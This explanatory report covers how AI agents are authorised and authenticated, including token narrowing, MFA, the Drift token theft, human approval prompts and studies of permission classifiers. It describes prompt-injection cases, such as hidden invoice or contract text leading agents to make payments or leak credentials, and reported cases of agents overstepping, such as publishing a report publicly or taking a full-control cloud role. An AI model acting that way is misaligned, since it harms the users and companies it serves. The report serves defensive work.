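A chain of names shows who was involved, but it doesn't limit what the last agent can do. To set that limit, each hand-over has to follow a rule called scope attenuation, which lets it remove permissions but never add any. Suppose the invoice agent can read all invoices and prepare payments, and asks a subagent to extract the due dates from the March invoices. The subagent should get permission to read the March invoices and nothing else. A hidden instruction in one of them might still trick the subagent into reporting a false date, but the subagent could not prepare a payment.

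South describes two ways to enforce the rule. With token exchange, the authorization server issues a narrower token for each subagent. The company keeps central control, but each hand-over adds a short delay. The alternative is a token format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, in which any holder can add a restriction but cryptography prevents anyone from removing one. An agent can narrow such a token without contacting a server, but it is harder for the company to withdraw authority that agents have already passed on.

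Dantuluri and Sundi measured the effect of narrowing a subagent's token in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios. A compromised subagent that held the main agent's token could reach all 8,100 combinations of tools and resources in their simulated company. With a narrowed token, it could reach an average of 1.5, exactly those in its assigned task. The size of this difference is a poor guide to what would happen in a real company, because the researchers chose the number of combinations and defined every task precisely. But in a real company, too, narrowing makes the damage depend on the size of the task instead of the size of the company.

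Real services make the rule harder to apply because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, the services have no shared vocabulary for checking which of two permissions is narrower. One service may call a permission "viewer" and another "files.read". A related weakness of MCP is that an agent logged in to a server can generally use every tool on it, so access to a ticket system may include deleting tickets as well as reading them.

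OpenAI recommends starting with a token for the task. When a clerk asks the agent to process the March invoices, the system creates a token that records the clerk, the running agent and the permitted purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for one resource and one kind of action, such as one to read the invoices and another to prepare payments for them. If the agent then tries to renew the document-signing subscription, the server can refuse it a credential, even though the amount and the vendor are acceptable. South suggests also limiting how many times a credential works. An agent can do a great deal in five minutes, so a limit of ten operations may restrict it more than an early expiry time would.

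### The confused deputy

Narrow tokens help with an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which someone who lacks a permission gets a program that has it to act for them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory that also held the billing file. A user who had no permission to change the billing file told the compiler to save debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote it.

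The compiler used its own authority to carry out the user's request, and an agent with its own identity can make the same mistake. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it does administrative work there. If the agent answers, it gives the employee access that no administrator granted. A token limited to the rights that both the employee and the agent have would prevent this, because the database would refuse the request.

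Such a token is less effective when the request comes from a document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance subagent, but not the restriction to reading. The subagent presents a valid credential and the payment goes through. If the user has permission to make payments, the combined token would allow this one. Only a limit tied to the task of reading and summarising would stop it.

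*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that developers generally don't train language models to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. An agent that lacks a permission can therefore ask an agent that has it, without needing to trick it. Because the second agent is likely to cooperate, the credential or the service has to enforce the limit.

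### One agent in a shared channel

OAuth lets an application act for one person, but teams increasingly put an agent in a chat channel where several people read its answers. Suppose Ana is allowed to read files A to J and Ben is allowed to read files F to M. Both belong to a channel where an agent answers questions about the files. What the agent can reveal depends on whose permissions it uses.

| Permissions the agent uses | Files it can reveal in the channel | Files closed to one of the readers |
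|---|---|---|
| Ana's | A to J (ten files) | A to E, closed to Ben |
| Ben's | F to M (eight files) | K to M, closed to Ana |
| Both people's, added together | A to M (thirteen files) | A to E, closed to Ben, and K to M, closed to Ana |
| The overlap | F to J (five files) | None |

With Ana's token, the agent can reveal ten files, five of which Ben is not allowed to read. This can happen without an attack when Ana uses a valid token to ask a question she is entitled to ask, and Ben reads the answer. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a channel and discloses salaries because the officer is allowed to see them. South found no standard method for limiting an agent to the permissions that all members of a channel share.

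Let *V* be the set of people who can see the conversation and *R(f)* the set of people who may read file *f*. The agent may use the file only if *V* ⊆ *R(f)*, meaning that everyone who can see the conversation may read it. When Ana talks to the agent alone, the agent may use files A to J. When Ben joins, it may use only F to J. If a third colleague who may read only J also joins, it may use only J.

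Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, applies this rule to an agent's memory. The system labels each remembered fact with the people who were present when the agent learned it. It admits the fact to a later conversation only if every current participant is on that list. If it cannot establish who is present, it admits only public facts. In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the model. This confirms that the software followed the rule, but it doesn't show how the rule would perform in a real company, where the list of participants may be wrong.

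The check has to happen before the model reads the material. An agent that read file B for Ana in the morning may still have its contents in memory when Ben asks a question in the afternoon. *CoSec* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent acts for one user among people with different permissions, covers a similar risk. The agent can still access information it obtained in one group when it is working in another, where it has no authority to use or disclose that information.

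Restricting an agent to the overlap in members' permissions makes it less useful. The members of a two-hundred-person channel may share access to almost nothing, and Ana will find it odd that the agent refuses to discuss a file she opened an hour ago. The agent could answer her in a private message. New members who can scroll back through the channel may also see information they lack permission to view, because the agent based its earlier answers on the permissions of a smaller group. Employees who post in a channel face the same problem, but they usually have some idea of who is reading.

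### What current mechanisms enforce

Zhou and Zhang sort recent research on agents' access into four groups. The methods in each group enforce a different part of what a person authorised, and each depends on another part of the system working correctly.

| Mechanism | What it enforces | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rules | Limits drawn from the task, company policy or the user's preferences | Rules that match what people meant, and trustworthy information about the task |
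| Identity and delegation | A link between the agent and the person it acts for, and limits on what it can pass on | Reliable identity issuers, and services that verify and interpret the limits correctly |
| Checks on actions and resources | Refusal of tool calls, web requests or file access outside the limits | Checks on every route to the resource, and accurate descriptions of what each tool does |
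| Information-flow control | Limits on where data may go after the agent has read it | Accurate labels on the data, and rules for releasing it |

Restrictions can be lost between these mechanisms even when each one works correctly. In an example from the survey, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this accurately, but the system then issues a credential with only the general permission "send mail". The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver any message to anyone. To prevent this, the mail service has to receive the full restriction, or something else has to check the message before it gets there.

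Separate limits can also add up to more than the user allowed. Suppose an agent may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two subagents, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their limits, but the company receives two items. Narrowing each token does not help, because neither token is too broad. The subagents need a shared record where one reserves the purchase before making it, which prevents the other from buying a second item. Databases have handled such reservations for decades. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to an error by splitting the order or switching to a different tool, and the system may then fail to recognise the second attempt as a repeat of the first.

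### Least privilege without a list of needs

Least privilege remains a sound principle for agents, and the case for it is stronger than it was for employees, who left most of their excess access unused. It is still hard to apply because the access a task needs often becomes clear only during the work.

The permissions a task needs may depend on how the agent carries it out. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare the same report. An agent could process approved records on the company's own machines, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, but the report can be prepared without the extra access. A system that grants exactly what a plan needs would approve both plans. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions and ask for more only if it finds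 none.

Another approach is to predict which permissions a task needs from its description. Noyan trained a small language model to do this, using 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments and 15 types of permission. Compared with granting every permission, role-based limits removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by how dangerous each permission was. Adding the predictions raised this to 84.4%.

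However, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had set 10% as the most a company could accept. The 84.4% figure also includes permissions the model removed by mistake, so it overstates the benefit. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld necessary permissions in only 11% of tasks but granted more unnecessary ones. An attacker who can alter the task description can also make the predictor grant too much. A company where one task in five stalls will be tempted to widen permissions until the complaints stop, which would give its agents the same overly broad access its employees have.

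*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes letting an agent's permissions grow and shrink as it works. The agent starts with a small baseline and can request more within limits set by its owner. Each extension uses part of a budget, powerful permissions use more of it, and some combinations are forbidden however much remains. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission would use while it plans, and it can give back permissions it no longer needs. This design doesn't depend on anyone knowing in advance every permission a task will require, but it is still a proposal. The owner must also set an outer limit and decide sensibly how much of the budget each permission uses. That is easier than listing every permission for every task, but the owner still has to judge what the agent might reasonably need.

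## Multi-factor authentication

Permissions protect a company only if the person using an account is the one it belongs to. MFA checks this at login, and its proofs fall into three kinds: something the person knows, something they have and something they are.

A password shows only that whoever is logging in knows it. A six-digit code from an authenticator app shows that they have the device running the app, usually a phone. The app and the login service hold the same secret key, and each calculates the code from that key and the current time. A fingerprint shows that a finger matches a stored sample, though not with certainty. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its digital identity guidelines, allows at most one false match in 10,000 and accepts biometrics only together with a physical device.

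Attackers can phish both passwords and one-time codes. The employee types them into a fake login page, and the attacker's server forwards them to the real one within seconds. The real site can't detect this because nothing in the code ties it to the page where the employee typed it.

A passkey removes this weakness. When an employee registers one, the device creates a pair of keys for that website's domain, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At each login the site sends a random number, the employee unlocks the private key with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number. The site checks the signature with the public key. A lookalike page has a different domain, so the device has no matching key and the attacker gets nothing to forward. The employee doesn't have to notice the misspelt address, which fits NIST's definition of phishing resistance as protection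 that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant".

A successful passkey login is therefore evidence that a particular person was present with a particular device at that moment. However, a colleague who knows the PIN could have unlocked the device. Many passkeys also synchronise through a cloud account, so the device may be any of the employee's devices that hold a copy. Only NIST's highest assurance level requires keys that cannot leave their hardware.

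### A login at 9:00 and a payment at 14:00

Suppose an accounts clerk logs in with a passkey at 9:00 by touching the fingerprint reader on a laptop. The clerk asks the invoice agent to work through the March invoices and agrees to the permissions it requests. The agent receives an access token and a refresh token. At noon the clerk closes the laptop and goes to a meeting. At 14:00 the agent instructs the payment system to send €8,000 to a supplier's new bank account.

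The payment system checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers payments. The token passes all three checks, but they don't show why the payment is happening. The clerk may have sent an instruction from a phone at 13:55. The agent may have chosen the payment itself to pursue the goal it received that morning, or it may have followed an instruction hidden in an invoice. A thief may have copied the token and be using it from another country. The 9:00 login is the same in every case because it ended before any of these things happened.

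NIST's *Session Management*, another part of the same guidelines, forbids services from treating an access token alone as a sign that the person is present, because the token may stay valid long after the person has left.

The delay between login and action mattered less before agents, because a conventional program's code already determines at 9:00 what it will do at 14:00. An agent may choose its 14:00 action at 13:59, based on documents that nobody had read when the user logged in.

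### What companies do when an agent meets an MFA prompt

An agent running unattended cannot touch a fingerprint reader or take a code from someone's phone. According to *MFA for AI agents* (2026), a blog post by WorkOS, which sells login systems, the agent usually gets stuck or the developers find a way around the prompt.

The simplest way to get an agent past multi-factor authentication is to exempt its account, so that it logs in with a password alone. Anyone who steals the password can then log in from anywhere, unless the company also restricts which network addresses it accepts. The exemption does more harm if the agent uses an employee's account, because the employee loses the protection too.

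A developer can instead store the second factor where the agent can use it. This is easy with an authenticator app, since any program that has the secret key can calculate the codes. But if the key is in the same password vault as the password, a thief who opens the vault gets both, so the second factor adds almost no protection. The log still records a successful MFA login, so an investigator may wrongly conclude that a person was present.

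A company can also give an agent access to login codes by accident. An agent that reads an employee's mailbox can read any codes that arrive there. NIST does not accept email as a channel for these codes, but many services still use it.

If the agent uses an employee's logged-in session, the login is as reliable as before, but the protections after login are weaker. Services often log people out after a period of inactivity, in case they have walked away. Under NIST's rules, any activity in the session restarts the inactivity timer. An agent that clicks every few minutes can therefore keep the session open while the employee is at lunch, until an overall time limit ends it.

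Even then, the employee may not have to log in again, because the application and the identity provider keep separate sessions. If the identity provider's session is still open, the provider can confirm the employee's identity to the application without a new check.

A long-lived API key works without a login. The developer may have used a passkey to reach the page that issued the key, but a service that receives the key a year later can verify only that the sender has a copy. WorkOS overstates the problem when it calls bypassing MFA with long-lived tokens and over-permissioned service accounts "arguably worse than having no MFA at all", because MFA still protects the employees' accounts. But managers may wrongly believe that the company's MFA policy covers every account.

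Companies don't need these workarounds if the agent has its own identity and proves it with a method designed for software, such as a workload certificate. Exempting the agent's account from MFA then does little harm, because another check takes its place.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift, owned by the software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer and support records. Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections.

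The security firm Mandiant found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from it, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and stole customers' tokens.

Google's threat researchers published the main account of what followed, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It dates the use of the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, querying support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities, and then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens for a separate email connection to open a very small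 number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens for the Salesforce connection on 20 August.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, reconstructed the attack on its own systems minute by minute. The attacker entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and returned over several days to count records and learn the system's limits. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

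The number of companies that lost data is less certain. Austin Larsen of Google spoke of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Both may be true, because Google's figure includes organisations where theft was only possible, and several hundred companies would be a small share of Salesforce's customers.

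MFA did not protect the affected companies, and requiring passkeys from every employee would not have either, because the attacker never had to log in as an employee. Someone at each company had already approved the connection to Drift, perhaps months earlier and perhaps with a passkey. From then on, Salesforce accepted the token as sufficient proof, even when the attacker presented it. Valenzuela's *The Agent Identity Problem* makes the general point that whoever holds a stolen token has access without entering a password or completing an MFA challenge.

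The attacker did not need to trick Drift's language model either. A conventional application that stored the same tokens would have been equally exposed, so the case is evidence about stored tokens, not agent behavior. The case still matters for agents because a useful agent needs access to many systems, and its vendor may hold every customer's tokens.

Restricting network addresses might have stopped much of the theft. Clari/Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses. The attacker connected from rented cloud servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A Salesforce system that accepted Drift's token only from those listed addresses would have blocked the attacker's requests. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions for every outside connection.

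A similar theft came to light in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), an intruder got into the cloud systems of Context, an AI tool maker, and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some of Context's consumer users. The intruder appears to have used one of these tokens to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company that was not a Context customer.

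### A weaker entrance for agents

A company can also have strong MFA on its login page while an agent platform accepts weaker proof of identity elsewhere. This happened with ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use for internal requests such as IT support. Its chatbot can take messages from outside services like Slack, and ServiceNow had added channels that let outside software communicate with its AI agents.

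*Agentic AI security vulnerability*, a report by AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, describes two weaknesses in these channels. The channels used the same secret for every ServiceNow customer, and they matched a sender to an employee's account by email address alone. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator without a password or second factor.

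AppOmni considered this impersonation a minor risk on its own, because an attacker could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff. The AI agents made it serious, because one that came with the product could create records anywhere in the system. AppOmni's researcher used it to create an account with full administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation, which the researcher gave while still posing as the administrator.

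AppOmni, which sells security products for ServiceNow, called the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. That ranking is AppOmni's own judgement, but ServiceNow confirmed that an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow's description appears in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute. ServiceNow fixed its hosted systems in October 2025, a week after AppOmni reported the problem, and the details became public in January 2026. ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026).

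Ordinary MFA would have worked here, because an employee is present when linking a Slack account to a ServiceNow account and can complete the check then. AppOmni writes that requiring MFA for this step would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. It also warns administrators that changing the setting is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must carry out the check.

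It is hard to say how common such entrances are. WorkOS mentions a scan of nearly 2,000 publicly accessible MCP servers in which every verified server lacked authentication. But it doesn't say how many servers the scan verified, so the finding supports only the conclusion that some companies leave these servers open.

### Proofs that software can give

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A key-bound token works only with a private key. The agent's software creates a key pair and sends the public key when it asks for a token, and the server records a fingerprint of that key in the token. With each later request, the software signs a short message that includes the service's address and the time. The service checks this signature against the fingerprint. A thief who has copied only the token cannot use it, because they cannot produce the signature.

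OAuth's standard method for binding a token to a key the client holds is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). NIST describes an emerging specification, device-bound session credentials, that applies the same idea to browser sessions.

The protection depends on where the private key is stored. If Drift had kept both the tokens and their keys as files in its cloud systems, the attacker could have taken both. Special hardware can prevent copying by signing messages without releasing the key. An intruder inside the system might still get the hardware to sign requests, but only until the company shut them out.

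Attestation is proof of which code is running on which machine. In one common form, a security chip records a hash of each piece of software as the machine loads it, then signs the list. The authorization server compares the list with approved values and issues a token only if they match. A thief who copies the agent's files to another laptop would fail this check, much as a thief with an employee's password fails without the employee's phone. WorkOS notes that cloud providers already vouch for programs running on their own platforms, but agents that work across several providers often still use permanent keys.

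Short token lifetimes limit how long a stolen token works. They would have done little for Cloudflare on 17 August, when the export took less than four minutes. They could have made it harder for the attacker to keep returning over the previous five days, but only if the attacker had no refresh token.

| What goes wrong | Key-bound token | Attestation | Short lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the token but not the key | The copy is useless | No effect on a token already issued | The copy stops working sooner |
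| An intruder controls the agent's machine | No protection while the intruder is inside | May reveal altered software | Little effect, because the machine can get new tokens |
| Someone replaces the agent's code | No effect | The new code gets no token | Old tokens soon expire |
| A hidden instruction misleads the agent | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A misled agent passes all these checks and can also present a valid workload certificate. In an example from Valenzuela, hidden text in a vendor's contract makes an agent send credentials to an outside address, while the user receives an ordinary summary. Valenzuela concludes that defenders have to examine what an agent does, because a misled agent's identity, device and network address can all be genuine.

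### Protecting the people in charge of agents

MFA is as useful as before for the people who create, authorise and administer agents. An attacker who can log in as an administrator can create a new agent, connect it to the company's mailboxes or change existing agents' instructions, all without stealing an agent's token. One administrator may be responsible for hundreds of agents, so a single stolen login can do more damage than when the administrator managed only employees' accounts.

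These people should therefore have the strongest form of MFA, a passkey whose key cannot leave its hardware. They should also have to log in again before they connect an agent to a new system or widen its permissions, because a login at 9:00 is weak evidence of who is making a change at 14:00. After the Drift theft, Clari/Salesloft strengthened logins for privileged users and shortened sessions on internal systems. It also stopped people from accessing its GitHub account with personal access tokens, a type of long-lived key that the attacker had used to search for secrets.

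A passkey cannot protect someone who approves a malicious request on a genuine website. Valenzuela lists abusing device codes among the ways attackers obtain tokens. Device codes let people log in on equipment without a keyboard, such as a meeting-room screen. The screen displays a code, and the employee enters it on the genuine login page using a phone or laptop. An attacker can start such a login and persuade an employee to enter the code. The passkey works normally because the page is genuine, but the token goes to the attacker. Companies can turn off device codes where nobody needs them and require an administrator to approve any new application before employees connect it to their accounts.

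## Asking a person to approve what the agent does

Identity vendors propose asking the person to approve each sensitive step when the agent reaches it, because a passkey login at 9:00 does not show that the person approved a payment at 14:00. The agent pauses, the person logs in on a phone and approves the step, and the agent then receives the permission it lacked. This is a use of step-up authentication, in which a service requires fresh or stronger proof of identity before a risky action, as many banks do for large transfers.

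Approval is attractive because companies already have an identity provider, registered phones and employees who know how to answer a prompt. It also records a named person's decision. But it takes more judgment than MFA, because approval protects the company only if the employee understands each request and refuses the bad ones.

### How the request reaches a phone

Vendors can build this on a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, designed it for cases such as a bank teller who needs a customer to confirm their identity on their own phone. With an agent, it works like this:

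1. The agent's software proves its own identity to the identity provider, names the person and lists the permissions it wants. It may add a short message for the person to read.
2. The provider checks the request and returns a reference number and an expiry time.
3. The provider contacts the person's phone. The person authenticates there, for example with a passkey, and approves or denies the request.
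4. The agent's software collects the answer. Depending on the setup, it asks the provider every few seconds, waits for a notification or receives the result directly.
5. If the person approved, the provider issues an access token. If the person refused or didn't answer in time, the agent gets an error.

WSO2's *Access Control for Ambient Agents*, a tutorial from a company that sells identity software, applies CIBA to an agent that watches share prices for an investor, Alice. The agent's own token lets it read prices but not trade. At 3 a.m. a share falls by 15% and the agent tries to buy, but the trading server refuses. The agent then sends a CIBA request with a message describing the proposed purchase of 35 shares at $139.45. Alice gets an email, logs in and approves, and the agent receives a delegated token.

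Alice has 120 seconds to answer, so she could miss the request if she is asleep. A bigger problem is that she approves one purchase, but the token lets the agent trade for an hour. To prevent this, the trading server would have to check each order against the share, quantity and price she approved.

### What the approver has to see

The message to the person is optional in CIBA, and Fernandez and colleagues recommend keeping it short. They intended it mainly to show the same code on the phone and on the device that started the request, so the person can check that the two belong together. An agent working alone has no screen in front of the person, so the message has to explain the request instead. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity network, requires a readable statement of purpose in its version of the standard, although that version covers sharing identity data, not agents' actions.

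The invoice agent needs a clerk's approval for its 14:00 payment of €8,000 to a supplier's new bank account. A clerk who is asked only to "approve payment access" learns almost nothing about the payment. A useful request includes the action (pay €8,000), the resource (the company's main account) and the destination (a bank account added to the supplier's record yesterday). The destination matters most here, because the amount and the supplier both look normal. A clerk who sees that the account is new can phone the supplier before answering.

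In WSO2's example, the agent writes the message. If hidden text in an invoice has misled the agent, the message may mislead the clerk as well. It would be safer for the payment system to write the message from the order it is about to carry out.

Even an exact description of an action may not reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a common command that cleans up a software project and rebuilds it. A separate file in each project defines what "clean" means, so the same command can delete only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. The paper's system, Caper, first runs every command in an isolated environment and gives an automated approver a report of the files the command changed and the connections it attempted.

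The researchers tested Caper on tasks with harmful code hidden inside ordinary tools. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. A report like Caper's could help a human approver. But nobody can try out a real payment or email and then undo it, so the approver still depends on the description of those actions.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

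A clear message helps only if the person reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of whether people do. Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

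Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated classifier, a language model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would therefore have stopped only six more commands. Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

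Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command would not have destroyed any of their own work. The commands were artificial and, by Anthropic's description, obviously dangerous. A developer who might lose a real database would probably refuse more often, though subtler commands would be harder to spot. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how an employee would do at work, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

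In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. Users may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people review a plan more carefully than one command in a long series. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts.

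Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm and the sample contained only flagged sessions.

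### What automated checkers miss

Anthropic introduced the classifier in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. Other actions go through a fast filter that tends to block, and the classifier model reasons about those the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to take over, or the session ends if nobody is available.

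In tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. It also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. That sample is small because such cases can be collected only after they occur in real work.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

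Independent researchers found the same weakness on a larger scale. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on deliberately vague requests. In one example, a user asks the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

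The three checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went too far, although the 54% comes from only 24 actions. Stronger models did not reliably help. In 132 of 143 cases, neither the request nor anything the agent had read included the rule that the action broke. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones.

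These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's August study. A classifier can detect a command that would be dangerous in almost any project, but it cannot detect that certain files belong to a colleague, or that only the finance director may sign a contract, unless someone has given it that information. Codex's checker also approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, often because it rated the damage as small or reversible.

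Anthropic has since strengthened its classifier. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the classifier is now on by default on every plan.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers and employees rely on. In March it wrote that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". This advice is consistent with the tester study only if the review is actually careful, and a person who clicks through dozens of prompts isn't reviewing carefully.

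### Approval fatigue outside Anthropic's study

Companies had a version of this problem before agents arrived. Many MFA apps ask employees to confirm a login by tapping a prompt on their phone. An attacker who has the password can trigger repeated prompts until the employee taps one to make them stop. CIBA includes an optional defence, a secret code that the person must give before anyone can send a request to their phone. The code doesn't suit an agent working overnight, because the software isn't allowed to store it and nobody is there to supply it.

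An employee who gets a login prompt when they aren't logging in should always reject it. An agent's prompts are harder to judge because they come from work the employee assigned, and nearly all of them should be approved. The employee has to spot the rare exception among requests that look alike.

Surveys suggest that many developers approve agent actions without reviewing them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully checked the agent's code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70%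 against 43%), even after the researchers accounted for how much each developer used agents.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, in which 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the true ones are probably worse. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so their attention does respond to risk.

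Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files.

### Few approvals, on steps that matter

The evidence favours asking people rarely, about steps with serious consequences, and letting rules decide the rest. A company might divide the invoice agent's work like this:

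| Step | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read an invoice and match it to a purchase order | A rule allows it |
| Pay a matching invoice to a known account, below a fixed limit | A rule allows it |
| Pay into a bank account added this month | A person approves |
| Renew a subscription, which creates a new contract | A person approves |
| Send the supplier list outside the company | A rule refuses it |

Current products don't make it easy for a person to approve what an agent does. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, compared them with five commercial agents, and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

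Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions exceeded the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions. Another group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 40% of the excessive actions.

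The group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. A rule of "never" for private data would have stopped every excessive look at it without blocking any necessary step, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. The simulation was short and involved no real money or data, so the percentages may not carry over to work. Still, a company probably shouldn't leave each employee to write the rules, and it should prefer rules that allow or forbid an action outright.

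The people who decided on every action in Yan's study did far better than Anthropic's testers. There were only 18 prompts in Yan's study, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions helped, but none of them is present when an employee has to approve a long series of technical commands that are almost always safe.

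A company can test its own approvers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person catches them. The same method would work for approvals. For example, the company could plant a harmless request to pay a fictitious account. An approver who fails to catch several planted requests may need fewer requests to review or better descriptions of each one.

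### What a plan leaves out

Even if people examine plans more closely than single steps, asking them to approve only the plan is risky, because an agent often departs from its plan when something goes wrong. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. A person could reasonably have approved "upload the report" or "set up billing access" without foreseeing either action. The classifier stopped both because it checked the actions themselves.

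A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. Each step may look acceptable alone, but together they leak the secret. Someone who sees the whole sequence has a better chance of noticing the leak.

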